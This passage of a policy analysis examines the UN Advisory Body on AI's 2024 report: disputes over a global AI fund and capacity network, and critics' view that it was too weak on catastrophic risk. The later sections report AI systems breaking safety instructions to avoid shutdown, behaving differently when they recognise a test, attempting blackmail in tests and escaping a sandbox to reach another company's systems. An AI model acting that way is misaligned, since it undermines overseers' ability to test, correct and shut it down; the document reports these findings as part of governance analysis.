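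## Too costly or too small: the dispute over money and inequality

Spreading AI to poorer countries mostly requires money, whereas monitoring red lines would have required states to give up some control. The Advisory Body asked for the money straight away. It recommended a global fund for AI (Recommendation 5) and a network of training and computing centres (Recommendation 4), through which the fund would pass on part of its money and equipment.

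The US government, an obvious potential donor, thought any new fund was premature. Scott Timcke of Research ICT Africa thought the Advisory Body had barely addressed the causes of inequality. Both could be right if donors won't pay for a fund large enough to make a difference.

### How $10 billion became "relatively modest"

The Advisory Body first proposed $10 billion in start-up money, in its briefing of 25 March 2024. The draft Compact dated 1 April proposed a fund of $100 million, a hundredth of that sum, even though the fund was meant to cover "emerging technologies" as well as AI. Lynch, who reported both figures, gives no calculation for either, so it is hard to tell whether $10 billion was an estimate of need or an opening bid.

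On cost, Chris Lu, the American ambassador, said the multilateral development banks were already making large investments "to connect the unconnected". These banks have capital, staff and long relationships with borrowers, which a new fund would have to build. But an internet connection doesn't give a university the computers to train an AI model, and the poorest countries would struggle to borrow the money for them.

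In September, six months after the proposal for a $10 billion fund, the Advisory Body named no sum. It wrote that a "relatively modest fund" could help build shared computing infrastructure for training small and medium-sized models. Governments were more cautious. In the Compact, they asked the Secretary-General for a report developing "innovative voluntary financing options" that took the Advisory Body's fund into account, according to the United Nations' *Objective 5.9*.

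The United Nations' *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025), which Guterres delivered in July, proposed starting with $1 billion to $3 billion. At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, he called for $3 billion, according to UN News' *From India, Guterres calls for $3 billion fund* (2026). That is 30 times the amount in the draft Compact and less than a third of what the Advisory Body first requested.

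### What the money was for

The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI wrote that none of the world's 100 leading high-performance computing clusters is in a developing country, and that only one African country has any in the top 300. It acknowledged in a footnote that this is a rough measure, because most of those clusters lack the specialised chips that advanced AI needs.

They also surveyed about 70 experts, who rated 13 possible reasons why poorer countries find it harder to benefit from AI. Poor infrastructure came first and lack of computing power second, followed by difficulties in training and keeping skilled people. The lack of international governance and standards came last. That is awkward for a body whose job was to recommend international governance, and it suggests that the fund and the network could matter more to these countries than another forum. The members can't have proposed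 them because of the survey, though, since it took place in August 2024 and the July draft already contained all seven recommendations.

The members suggested, as one example, that the fund could pay for a small model for training farmers in their own language, which no company has much commercial reason to build. Developers could also adapt existing open-source models using local data, which is far cheaper than training a model from scratch. They would book time on the fund's shared computers and pay "reasonable usage fees" towards the running costs. Companies could contribute computing time or training courses instead of cash.

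The network would have at least one or two centres in each region, offering fellowships and access to computing power elsewhere. The members called this a "distributed-CERN", after the physics laboratory where countries share equipment that none could easily afford alone. They noted that expensive machines often sit idle, so a team in a country without a suitable cluster might use one abroad at those times. They admitted that this is difficult in practice because different machines don't always work together and urgent jobs such as weather forecasting have to come first.

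### What each sum would buy

The Advisory Body wrote in another footnote that it knew of a company in the global South that had recently spent $70 million on a single three-month training run for a large language model. The table shows how many such runs each proposed sum would pay for. It also shows how much each country would receive if the sum were split equally among the 92 countries that the UN classes as vulnerable, namely the least developed countries, landlocked developing countries and small island states.

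| Date | Proposal | Sum | Complete training runs at $70 million | Equal share for each of 92 countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | Advisory Body's briefing | $10 billion | 142 | $109 million |
| April 2024 | Draft Compact | $100 million | 1 | $1.1 million |
| September 2024 | Final report | None given | | |
| July 2025 | Secretary-General's financing report | $1–3 billion | 14–42 | $11–33 million |
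| February 2026 | Secretary-General's target | $3 billion | 42 | $33 million |

Only the original $10 billion would have paid for one such run in every vulnerable country. The $3 billion would have paid for less than half a run per country. The draft Compact's $100 million would have paid for one run for all of them to share, with $30 million left over.

The comparison is a little unfair to the fund, which isn't meant to buy 92 large language models. Guterres wants to help a "cohort" of countries over two to four years, not all at once. If the cohort had 30 countries, $3 billion would come to $100 million each. The comparison also uses a 2024 price for rented machines, and the members wrote that owning the chips would have cost the company "many times less". That can only be true if the owner keeps using the chips long after the first run, but it is a reasonable argument for buying machines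 that many people share.

The advisory body's members noted that computing equipment gets "outmoded quickly", so a fund that buys chips will need to replace them within several years. But Guterres suggested a time-limited fund that would close once it had met its goals. Usage fees might cover maintenance after that, but they would have to come from people who use the shared machines because they can't afford commercial ones.

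### Timcke on data centres and capital

Timcke called the final report's approach "commendable" and credited the Advisory Body with seeing that a patchwork of rules favours countries and companies with a head start. His main objection was that it drew attention away from what he called the "materiality" of AI. Data centres are located in particular countries and subject to their laws, and somebody has the right to control them. Timcke thought appeals to shared commitments were unlikely to reconcile people who disagree about these matters.

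He has a point about principles. A government and a foreign cloud company can agree that countries should govern AI for the benefit of all and still disagree about whether the company may switch off a ministry's account. Ownership and the law of the place where the machines are located usually settle that dispute, rather than the principle.

Some of Timcke's more specific charges hold up better than others. He wrote that concerns about the concentration of power were "not as prominently featured compared to the first draft", presumably meaning the interim report. But the final text raises the subject repeatedly, including in passages on markets and competition law that business groups might have disliked. The members argued that wider access to computing would help address the "disproportionate power" of a handful of technology companies, and they wanted their data framework to limit "further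 economic concentration". They also reported a complaint from readers that the interim report had not properly explained how companies' practices with training data lead to concentration.

His claim that there is "an absence of concerted efforts to direct investment towards the Global South" is also too strong. Recommendation 5 attempts this through a fund, which he mentions earlier in the article. He could fairly have said that the attempt was voluntary and had no budget.

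Timcke has a stronger case on ownership. None of the seven recommendations would change who owns a data centre. The members left competition policy to national and regional authorities, which is legally correct but doesn't much help a small country whose regulator has little leverage over a company based in California. They wanted the network to encourage national centres rather than gather hardware itself. Researchers can book time on a shared cluster, but its owner can still change the terms of access.

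Guterres came closer to Timcke's view in his 2025 financing report. He warned that countries without their own AI capacity risked becoming "merely consumers of, or resource providers for" technology designed elsewhere, and he called local infrastructure important for national autonomy. Yet for the poorest countries he recommended only a small amount of local computing, supplemented by cloud services. Their unreliable electricity means they probably couldn't run more at first, but using cloud services would make them customers of the large cloud companies.

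### The promise of a floor

The Advisory Body anticipated the criticism that the fund was too small. It wrote that it would be "unrealistic" to promise access to computing power that even the richest countries and companies struggle to buy. The fund was meant to "put a floor under the AI divide", so that every country had at least some skills, data and computing power. The body added that the answer "may not always be more compute".

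Guterres has since described what the floor would look like, sorting countries into five tiers from "AI nascent" (tier 0) to "AI developers" (tier 4). Countries in tier 0 have few experts and little usable data, and most have no national AI strategy. In 2024, 84 per cent of the least developed countries lacked one. The $1 billion to $3 billion would mainly help countries move from tier 0 to tier 1, where universities or government institutions have basic computing and officials are testing AI in areas such as health and farming. Private companies would still show little interest in helping countries at that level. The aim is useful but limited, since a country that reached tier 1 would still be three tiers below the leaders.

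A floor addresses deprivation, but Timcke was writing about inequality. Suppose the fund doubles the computing power available to Guinea while American companies triple theirs. Guinea would be better off, but the gap would have grown. The Advisory Body could fairly count that as a success, and Timcke could just as fairly cite it as an example of the inequality he criticized.

The advisory body's members acknowledged that poor countries can't develop AI capacity without reliable electricity and internet access. They supported calls to invest in both, but the fund they proposed was not meant to pay for either. In July 2026 Guterres said that a third of humanity was still offline. Some governments might do more for AI by investing in their electricity supply than in what the fund would cover. The case for a separate AI fund is strongest in countries that already have a working university network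 but lack the people and machines to use it.

Some leaders of rich countries have asked for more than a minimum level of support. At the General Assembly in September 2026, President Emmanuel Macron of France said that every region should develop its own computing power and large language models, according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). His proposal is closer to what Timcke wants than anything in recommendation 5, though French companies might want to sell the equipment.

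### What developing countries and campaigners asked for

Several governments in the global South have treated the Advisory Body's proposals as something to build on rather than simply repeating Timcke's criticism, and a few want to be providers as well as recipients.

At the General Assembly in 2025, Saudi Arabia and Kenya urged other governments to help create the global network of centres, following an invitation in Guterres's financing report, according to Alriyadh Daily's *Saudi Arabia, Kenya Call for Inclusive AI Capacity-Building at High-Level UNGA Event*. India offered IIT-Madras, one of its leading engineering schools. S. Krishnan, the senior official at India's technology ministry, presented this as support for the global South, according to Chemical Industry Digest's *IIT-Madras Selected as UN COE for AI by India*. India therefore appears in the plan as a provider of training, unlike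 a country without an AI strategy.

China has its own reasons for supporting this UN work. During the 2024 Compact talks, it called for more money for digital infrastructure and "full and equal access of developing countries to AI technologies". It also wanted the UN to be the main channel for AI governance. Poorer countries may benefit from Chinese training and equipment whatever China's motive, but they would have reason to worry if one country supplied most of it.

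Civil society groups have been more concerned with what capacity building should contain. After the first Global Dialogue in July 2026, the Global Digital Justice Forum, the Global South Alliance and three other coalitions published a joint response, which CADE's *Civil society read-out report on inaugural United Nations Global Dialogue* summarises. They were responding to the Dialogue rather than the 2024 report, but raised many of the same issues. They warned that AI may reinforce inequalities between North and South. They wanted training to cover institutions and human rights as well as technical skills, and local people to help design the models.

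The coalitions' comments on data are the most relevant to the Advisory Body's plans. The Body's members had worried about "missing" data, because a farmer or borrower whose life leaves no digital record may get nothing from AI or be unable to get credit. The coalitions agreed that more data about poorly documented groups was needed, but they insisted on consent and on communities' right to look after their own data. The Advisory Body's data trusts would suit them fairly well, because the people who supply the data set the terms. Its proposed global marketplaces for anonymised data might not, since removing names doesn't give a community any say over who profits from its data.

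The Group of 77, a bloc of developing countries, objected to one version of the Compact in July 2024, but accounts of the dispute don't explain whether money was the reason. Its members include India, Brazil and Saudi Arabia, which can offer computing power and training, as well as Guinea and Ethiopia, which will mostly need them. They can probably agree that rich countries should pay more, but it would be harder to agree on who should receive the money first.

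### The network came first

In *Secretary-General's remarks at High-level Multi-Stakeholder Informal Meeting* (September 2025), Guterres named policy, science and capacity as the three pillars of the UN's work on AI. The General Assembly had just created bodies for policy and science, but capacity depended on what countries chose to offer.

By the New Delhi summit in February 2026, 14 countries belonged to the network. Digital Watch's *Panel Discussion AI & Cybersecurity* lists six from Africa (Ethiopia, Guinea, Kenya, Rwanda, Senegal and South Africa) and five from Asia (China, India, Kazakhstan, Saudi Arabia and Vietnam). The other three were Brazil, Slovakia, and Trinidad and Tobago. The number of African members is encouraging for a project meant to reach countries that other initiatives left out. None of the seven countries that had joined every initiative in the Advisory Body's sample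 was on the list. China was the only member with companies near the frontier of AI.

The network formally started in Geneva on 5 July 2026, the day before the Global Dialogue opened. The Shanghai Municipal Government's *UN-promoted global AI network established in Geneva* (2026) reports that it included institutions from Africa, Asia, Europe, Latin America and the Caribbean. The Hunan Provincial Government's *China Attends Launch of Global AI Capacity Development Network* (2026) reports that Shen Jian, a Chinese diplomat, welcomed it as a way to ensure "equal participation, joint development, and shared benefits". Less than two weeks later, Guterres said more than 20 countries had nominated centres.

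The network (recommendation 4) now exists, at least as an institution, while the fund (recommendation 5) has lagged behind, most likely because of cost. A government can gain some prestige by nominating a university it already pays for. But the Advisory Body designed the two recommendations to work together, with the fund channelling resources to the network. Without new money, centres can still exchange courses and researchers, though they will find it harder to give foreign teams large amounts of computing time, because their own researchers would lose those hours.

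### Who could pay

According to the UN transcript, Guterres told the New Delhi summit that $3 billion was "less than one per cent of the annual revenue of a single tech company". That is true only of a company with annual revenue above $300 billion, so he meant one of the very largest. The comparison shows that the world can afford a fund of that size, but it doesn't give the company a reason to pay for it.

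The Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria is a better precedent. It has paid out more than $65 billion since 2002, an average of nearly $3 billion a year, which is close to the AI fund's whole initial target. But the health fund's donors could see what they were buying, such as drugs that kept people alive. A donor to the AI fund would be paying for a country to move from tier 0 to tier 1, which is harder to explain to taxpayers.

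The timing is also bad. In April 2026, Franczak and Abrar's *Moving from Crisis Management to Resource Mobilization in the UN80 Process* described one of the worst financial crises in the UN's history. Guterres had warned in January of "imminent financial collapse" as unpaid contributions reached a record, and rich countries were cutting their aid budgets sharply. Even a government that likes the AI fund might prefer to pay its overdue UN bills first.

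Guterres anticipated tight budgets, and his financing report set out several funding options. One is for large technology platforms to donate between 0.01 and 0.05 per cent of the value of relevant transactions. Raising $3 billion would take $6 trillion of transactions at the higher rate and $30 trillion at the lower. The model is a mandatory charge on airline passengers that has raised over $2.5 billion for Unitaid, a global health body, in nearly 20 years. A voluntary scheme would have to raise more money much faster, from companies that could stop donating at any time.

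Another idea is to issue bonds, as the vaccine alliance Gavi does. Donor governments make binding promises to pay over 10 to 20 years, and the World Bank sells bonds against those promises, so the money is available immediately. This nearly doubled Gavi's funding in its first five years. Bonds would suit training programmes, whose graduates may work for decades, better than computing equipment, because donors would still be paying for chips long after they had gone out of use.

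Creditors could also cancel a country's debt if it spent an equivalent amount on AI. The report describes this as "immediate fiscal relief", but that is doubtful if the country has to spend everything it saves. A government that owed $50 million would still have to spend $50 million. Spending it at home instead of sending it abroad is a real gain, but a finance minister might rather have spent it on clinics.

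Gifts in kind are the most promising way to build a large fund at low cost. A cloud company that donates computing time worth $100 million at list prices gives up much less than that if the machines would otherwise have been idle, and the recipient still gets the full amount of computing. The Advisory Body wanted the fund to accept such gifts, and so does Guterres.

Guterres's report suggests that companies could charge only what a service costs them, or less than the market price, "in exchange for access to emerging markets and talent pools". A ministry that builds its systems on donated cloud credits may have to keep buying from the same company when the credits run out. The cheapest fund for donors would best answer the cost objection, but it would also be the most likely to strengthen the ownership pattern Timcke criticised. Guterres proposed some protection, including public records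 of contributions and an advisory group without an undue share of commercial interests. Letting recipients move their data and models to another supplier would probably help more.

Other donors may prefer to fund programmes under their own names. The financing report cites a $60 billion fund that a summit on AI in Africa had resolved to create, and €200 billion of investment that the European Union had launched. The $3 billion for a UN fund looks small by comparison. But Guterres pointed out that several recent announcements did not clearly identify where the money would come from. Even if the African fund covered all 54 countries on the continent, 48 vulnerable countries elsewhere might get nothing from the new programmes. The best argument for a UN fund is that it could reach those countries, even if it is smaller than the others.

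Timcke borrows a useful way of thinking about the problem from the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who was discussing what the rich owe the poor. Some sacrifices are so small that the rich can't reasonably refuse them, and some are so large that the poor can't reasonably demand them. In between, there may be sacrifices that the poor can reasonably demand and the rich can reasonably refuse, and philosophers disagree about what to do in those cases.

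A $3 billion fund, split among many governments and companies, would cost each of them little and could plausibly give a few dozen countries their first useful AI capacity. Timcke's argument and Macron's speech imply a larger goal, which is to give every region its own data centres and advanced models. A fund large enough for that would be unaffordable, because it would cost many times more and would have to continue for as long as the leading companies kept spending.

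Even the smaller fund has been slow to arrive. In Shanghai on 17 July 2026, Guterres said he would "soon" present recommendations for it and asked governments for their support, according to Global Issues' *Guterres* (2026), which mentions no donor or sum raised. The obstacle was not a lack of interest in AI at the UN. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) notes that 128 of the 194 speeches in that September's general debate mentioned AI, compared with five speeches four years earlier, and that fair access to it was a prominent theme. But Guterres, the fund's most visible advocate, is stepping down after a decade in office, and his successor will have to decide whether to keep asking for the $3 billion. In *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI*, Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues (2026) call the time of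 his departure a critical moment for global AI governance.

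## The charge that it was too weak on catastrophic risk

Researchers who study catastrophic risk worry that advanced AI could do enormous harm everywhere, including in countries that hardly use it. They argue that only international action could prevent this and that the necessary institutions would take years to build, so governments would have to start before anyone could prove that the danger was real. On this view, the Advisory Body wasted a good opportunity by proposing little more than monitoring.

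*Governing AI for Humanity* accepts most of these premises. It says that nobody understands AI well enough to control its outputs fully, that the effects of bad decisions are likely to be global, and that if governments wait for a threat to emerge, their response may come too late. But it takes no position on how likely a catastrophe is, and none of its seven recommendations would stop anyone from building a dangerous system.

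### One sentence on extinction

The members mentioned extinction in a single sentence, which appears in both the executive summary and the closing discussion of institutions. They reported that some people they had consulted feared "darker futures, of division and unemployment, and even extinction". They then said they had focused on near-term opportunities and risks, "based on science". The wording suggests they thought the evidence for longer-term risks was weaker.

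The advisory body's members also declined to rank risks by size. They called listing every AI risk "a fool's errand" and instead sorted risks by who or what might suffer: individuals, politics and society, the economy, or the environment. This approach helps officials ask who should answer for a particular harm. In the case of children, for example, it led the members to discuss privacy, addictive design and impact assessments.

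The report's method of classifying risks by who is vulnerable suits catastrophic risks badly, because everyone is vulnerable to them. The advisory body put AI's interaction with chemical, biological and nuclear systems under individual health and safety, in the same entry as loneliness and self-driving cars. Its classification has no entry for people losing control of an AI system.

They returned to that possibility in paragraphs 205 to 208, where they suggested a "watching brief". Distinguished experts would look out for signs that the world needed a stronger institution, and the Scientific Panel could commission research on the question. The members named three possible thresholds for starting a formal process:

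- the prospect of someone developing uncontrollable or uncontainable AI
- the deployment of systems that nobody could trace to a person, a company or a state
- signs of "superintelligence", which they said AI systems did not yet show

If the risks became more acute, the case for larger institutions "may change" according to the report's executive summary, but "will change" according to its main text.

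### The survey of 348 experts

The members supported their choice of risks with a survey. Between 13 and 25 May 2024, the technology envoy's office polled 348 AI experts from 68 countries. It found them through its own and the Advisory Body's contacts, then used referrals to reach more people in under-represented regions. The experts rated 14 kinds of harm from 1 (not concerned) to 5 (very concerned). The table shows the four harms that worried them most and the two that worried them least.

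| Kind of harm | Concerned or very concerned | Average rating, Western group | Average rating, other regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damage to information integrity | 78% | 4.28 | 4.13 |
| Use by states in armed conflict | 75% | 4.03 | 4.20 |
| Inequality from unequal control of AI | 74% | 4.06 | 4.14 |
| Malicious use by non-state actors | 72% | 4.00 | 4.05 |
| Unintended autonomous actions by AI systems | 42% | 2.95 | 3.28 |
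| Unintended interactions among AI systems | 38% | 3.04 | 2.98 |

The envoy's office asked experts whether each harm would become substantially more serious or widespread in the next 18 months, which meant by November 2025. Their low concern about losing control of AI therefore does not show that they thought it a minor problem. An expert who saw a one-in-ten chance of disaster by 2040, but almost none before 2026, could truthfully have answered "not concerned", and so could one who thought the whole idea was science fiction.

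The survey's horizon was also too short for the decision the members had to make. They had estimated in their interim report that international enforcement and verification would take 36 months to set up, twice as long as the survey period. A second question about the next 10 or 20 years would have been easy to add.

The ratings don't separate likelihood from severity either, so an expert might have given the same score to a common nuisance and an unlikely disaster. The malicious use category, whose examples were crime and terrorism, could cover anything from online fraud to an engineered pandemic, so some of the 72 per cent who worried about it may have had a catastrophe in mind.

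The sample, drawn from the UN's networks, also wasn't a cross-section of AI researchers. Only 127 of the 348 respondents reported technical expertise in training or developing AI. Those 127 were slightly less concerned than the others about most kinds of harm, though the overall difference was tiny.

Still, some of the survey's results support the critics. Even over 18 months, 42 per cent of experts were concerned or very concerned about AI systems acting on their own in ways nobody intended, and only 14 per cent were not concerned at all. Experts outside the Western group were more worried about this than those inside it, by one of the largest margins in the survey. This counts against the idea that mainly rich countries worry about loss of control.

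### A reply from former presidents of the General Assembly

Researchers on catastrophic risk seem to have written little about the final report, so readers mostly have to infer their opinions of it from what they proposed instead. Some had engaged earlier. In *Input to UN Interim Report on Governing AI for Humanity*, Saad responded to the interim report after discussion with, or feedback from, several philosophers, including Toby Ord, who wrote a well-known book on existential risk.

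The closest thing to a direct reply came from a council of former presidents of the UN General Assembly. At a meeting in Seoul in 2024, they decided to convene experts on artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can handle a wide range of unfamiliar problems about as well as people or better. Their mandate, quoted in the blog post *Governance of the transition to AGI* (dw2, 2025), lists the Advisory Body's recommendations among efforts that "have focused more on narrower forms of AI".

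That description is a little unfair, since the Advisory Body wrote at length about general-purpose AI. But none of its recommendations deals specifically with systems far more capable than those of 2024.

The nine experts included the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and Jaan Tallinn, who had served on the Advisory Body. Tallinn's presence suggests that at least one member thought the subject needed more work. The Millennium Project's *High-Level AGI Expert Panel makes recommendations for the United Nations* (2025) announced the experts' report on 28 May. They warned that AGI might arrive before 2030 and that its effects might be irreversible. They asked the General Assembly to hold a session on AGI and consider four measures: an observatory to give early warnings, a certification system, a framework convention with red lines, and a feasibility study for a UN AGI agency.

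These experts were much more alarmed than the Advisory Body, but they asked only for a study on the agency. They also wanted the observatory to use the Scientific Panel's expertise. They differed from the Advisory Body mainly over the convention, which they wanted governments to start on immediately.

### A separate report on the most advanced systems

Three weeks before the final report came out, Pouget, Dennis and colleagues proposed dividing the scientific work in two because they thought no single institution could be fast, rigorous and acceptable to every government at once (*The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks*, 2024).

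In their plan, the UN would produce a broad report on AI's risks and benefits every few years, with governments' help. Their model was the UN's climate panel, where representatives of 195 governments approve the summary line by line. The process usually takes five to seven years, but governments find it harder to dismiss conclusions that their own delegates have accepted. A different organisation, such as the OECD or the International Science Council, would publish a narrower annual report, led by independent scientists, on the risks of the most advanced AI.

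Pouget and colleagues hadn't seen the final report, but they would probably have had doubts about it. The Advisory Body proposed a panel of independent experts who would cover the whole subject every year. Pouget and colleagues had warned against something very similar, because they feared that a purely scientific process at the UN might "dilute the content on AI risks" and still lack the legitimacy that comes from involving governments.

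Two assessments now exist, though not quite as Pouget and colleagues planned. The Bletchley report has continued outside the UN, with a new edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), published in February with contributions from more than 100 experts. Bengio has a role in both assessments, which fits Pouget and colleagues' suggestion that the two efforts share experts.

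The critics' fear of dilution has not come true so far, since the UN panel addressed loss of control quite bluntly in its first findings. Their point about legitimacy is stronger. Governments appointed the panel's members but don't approve its text, so a government that dislikes a finding can ignore it.

### A treaty with four levels of risk

The most detailed alternative came from the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, in *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues, 2024), also written before the final report. Cass-Beggs and colleagues thought the efforts then under way at the UN and the AI safety summits did not "appear on track" to handle the hardest cases, such as detecting or preventing the development of unacceptably dangerous systems. The final report would probably not have reassured them, since none of its recommendations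 would detect or prevent such development.

A framework convention is a treaty that states complete in stages. They first agree on general aims and procedures, then negotiate separate protocols on particular problems, so that an urgent protocol doesn't have to wait for the others. Cass-Beggs and colleagues wanted to begin with one on AI weapons and loss of control. It would sort AI systems into four tiers:

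1. Systems with negligible risk to global public safety would need no international rules.
2. Systems with manageable risk would need a licence based on common standards, which might include outside safety tests and protection against theft.
3. Riskier systems could exist only in a joint international laboratory, so that competing companies or countries would not cut corners.
4. Nobody could develop systems with unacceptable risk until adequate safety methods became available.

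Politicians would decide how much risk to accept, and scientists would estimate how much risk a system posed. The model is nuclear power, where regulators typically require the chance of severe damage to a reactor core to be below 1 in 10,000 per year.

This division of labour is sensible, but it depends on scientists being able to estimate the risk. Engineers can work out how often a reactor's pumps and valves fail, but nobody has a comparable method for AI. If experts can't tell whether a model's yearly chance of causing a catastrophe is one in a thousand or one in a million, they can't reliably put it in a tier. Governments could assume the worst and choose the higher tier. But that might move much of the leading companies' work into the joint laboratory or stop it altogether, and the countries that host those companies would probably resist.

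The proposal rests more on how bad a catastrophe would be than on how likely it is. Cass-Beggs and colleagues described a chance, "albeit small", that AI would pose global-scale risks within a few years. They also argued that countries would find it easier to agree on avoiding mass death than on sharing AI's benefits. The Advisory Body faced much the same uncertainty and concluded that experts should monitor the risks.

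### Red lines with a deadline

In September 2025, while world leaders were meeting at the General Assembly, campaigners published the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which asked governments to agree on binding limits by the end of 2026 and to have an independent body enforce them. It had more than 200 prominent signatories, including 10 Nobel laureates. The Advisory Body had called for clear red lines on military uses of AI, but for AI research it wrote that a red line "may one day be needed", like the restrictions on human cloning.

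In September 2026, The Next Web's *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* (2026) reported that the deadline was four months away and no such agreement existed. This is unsurprising, because the campaign gave governments about 15 months, while the Advisory Body had estimated in its interim report that negotiating new norms would take 24 to 36. Missing such a short deadline would be little evidence of whether red lines are a good idea, but it would support the critics' claim that governments need to begin early.

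The campaign must also decide what a red line should forbid. The EU's AI Act already bans some practices, such as social scoring and emotion recognition in workplaces, with fines of up to 7 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover. These bans restrict uses of AI, whereas people worried about catastrophe also want limits on what a system can do. A regulator can see that a company is scoring citizens, but may find it much harder to tell whether a model could escape its owner's control.

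### The case for putting present harms first

The Advisory Body had good reasons to concentrate on the near term. Researchers can count wrongful arrests or deepfakes and check whether a new rule reduces them, but they can't do this for a disaster that has never happened. The members also wanted the people most affected to help set the agenda. In the survey, 188 experts gave a meaningful answer when asked which groups might be harmed. Of these, 46 mentioned the global South and 43 mentioned marginalised communities, and a report about superintelligence would have had little to offer either group in 2024.

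Political support was another reason. Pouget and colleagues, who wanted more work on advanced AI, admitted that a narrow focus on its risks would frustrate many countries. Low-income countries, China and France worried about failing to benefit from the technology. Even among the countries involved in the Bletchley report, Ireland's representative complained that the interim version was "excessively negative" in tone.

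Present harms have also turned out to be serious. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) cites an estimate that 1.2 million children in 11 countries of the global South have had their images turned into sexualised deepfakes. It also links several deaths to chatbots that reinforced users' beliefs. Diplomats who discussed only extinction during those two years would have neglected these victims.

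This is a strong case for including present harms, but a weaker one for only monitoring catastrophic risk. Governments can work on both, as Cass-Beggs and colleagues pointed out. They can also do a good deal about present harms on their own. Kenya can ban discriminatory hiring software and prosecute people who make sexual deepfakes, but it can't stop a laboratory in California or Beijing from training a dangerous model. If the UN's job is to do what countries can't do alone, catastrophic risk deserves more of its time than many of the harms on the Advisory Body's list.

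Some practical measures could address both current harms and catastrophic risks. Independent testing, for example, could show whether a chatbot encourages suicidal users to harm themselves and whether it tries to avoid being shut down. Incident reports, which the Advisory Body wanted states to share voluntarily, could also cover both kinds of behavior.

### What the watchers have seen

The Scientific Panel has in effect taken on the job of monitoring catastrophic risk, and it reported far more quickly than the climate panel does. In July 2026 findings published by the United Nations, its 40 experts wrote that the gap between AI's capabilities and methods of managing risk "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". They described two main ways this could happen: people with little expertise could use AI for attacks in areas such as biotechnology and cybersecurity, or developers could lose control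 of AI systems.

The Panel found that reliable methods for controlling highly autonomous systems "are lacking". In laboratory tests, AI systems have broken safety instructions to avoid being shut down. Some can also recognise a test and behave differently during it, which makes a good result harder to trust. The Panel noted that nobody can guarantee that AI agents will follow instructions. In a United Nations press release, Bengio said that science "cannot guarantee" that increasingly capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm, either by itself or in the hands of malicious users.

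The lack of a guarantee is weak evidence by itself, because scientists rarely guarantee that anything is safe. The reports of systems disobeying instructions are stronger evidence, though laboratory tests don't show how often this would happen elsewhere or how much damage it would do. The Panel didn't estimate the probability of a catastrophe. But its members, who come from every region and include people who work for AI companies, broadly agreed on a conclusion much closer to the critics' position than to the Advisory Body's.

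António Guterres's message to governments at the launch was "Do not wait." He added that "we can no longer say we did not know", according to the transcript of the United Nations' *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel* (2026).

The Panel's warning came in its first findings, 21 months after the final report. The Panel cites a study that found the length of certain software tasks leading AI systems can complete has been doubling every four to seven months. At that rate, it would have grown between 8 and 40 times in those 21 months. The Panel describes an "evidence dilemma", in which clear evidence may come too late for governments to use. The Advisory Body had seen the same problem in 2024, but its solution was to collect more evidence.

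The Panel also wrote that government experts mostly receive the test results that developers choose to share. Developers design most of the safety tests for their own models. Medicines and aircraft undergo independent assessment, but according to the Panel, assurance of AI safety largely depends on "developer goodwill".

Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, went further than the Panel could. On 7 September 2026, he told the Human Rights Council that advanced AI could pose an existential risk, and he called on the countries involved in developing it to agree on red lines. According to The Next Web, he also asked for independent verification rather than reliance on companies' own reports. He said AI is too powerful if it "escapes its testing environment or blackmails developers" to avoid being switched off.

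By that standard, some existing systems are already too powerful. OpenAI had confirmed in July that one of its models broke out of a sandbox, an isolated testing environment, and reached the systems of another company, Hugging Face. More than one developer has published tests in which a model resorted to something like blackmail. Türk's wording may be too broad, since a model that attempts blackmail in an invented scenario might be easy to switch off in practice. But he named behaviour an inspector could look for, which the Advisory Body had not done.

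In the same speech, Türk raised AI's effects on jobs and democracy, and complained that "a handful of men" had almost unlimited power over the technology. He evidently didn't think the UN had to choose between addressing present harms and catastrophic ones.

### Whether AI has crossed the thresholds

The Advisory Body's three thresholds are vague, so any verdict depends partly on how strictly one reads them.

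| Threshold in the final report | Evidence by late 2026 | Crossed? |
|---|---|---|
| The prospect of uncontrollable or uncontainable systems | The Scientific Panel found no reliable way to control highly autonomous AI, and an OpenAI model escaped a sandbox | Yes, on a plain reading |
| Deployment of systems that nobody can trace to a person, company or state | Developers can't monitor models that people download and run themselves | Not clearly |
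| Signs of superintelligence | AI outperforms human researchers on some tasks and helps to build its successors | Arguable |

The members set the first threshold low, requiring only the "prospect" of someone developing an uncontainable system. The Panel treats loss of control as a growing risk with no adequate safeguards. Because the members didn't require such a system to exist, it isn't a fair objection that one escape proves only that one sandbox was badly built.

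The Panel warned that AI agents can cause harm "without an identifiable human in the loop", and that liability rules need to account for this. It was describing how the threshold might be crossed, not a case in which investigators found nobody behind a system.

Whether AI has shown signs of superintelligence depends on the definition, which the Advisory Body didn't provide. Cass-Beggs and colleagues defined it as AI that greatly outperforms people on most or all cognitive tasks. The Panel reported that AI agents beat human researchers on engineering tasks of up to two hours but did less well on eight-hour ones. It added that the test results were already out of date and that AI's real abilities were greater. It also reported that developers were using AI to write 75 per cent of their new code. These findings don't establish superintelligence, but the members asked only for qualities that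 "suggest" its emergence.

Nobody has the job of announcing that AI has crossed a threshold. The Panel can describe the evidence, but its mandate prevents it from telling governments what to do. Türk can call for red lines, but the Human Rights Council can't bind states. The Advisory Body wrote that any decision to begin a formal process would "naturally" lie with member states, without saying which of them could start it, what majority they would need or how soon they should respond. AI companies have gone further in one respect, since the Panel reports that leading developers have begun to restrict models that exceed certain risk thresholds, although they set these thresholds themselves and no outsider checks them.

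Member states could take up the question at the second Global Dialogue in May 2027 or when they review the Compact that September. Even a large majority might achieve little, because either the United States or China could refuse the inspections that a stronger agency would need. According to the Panel, the United States has 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest known AI clusters, and China has another 15 per cent.

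## The objection that AI is not for the UN to govern

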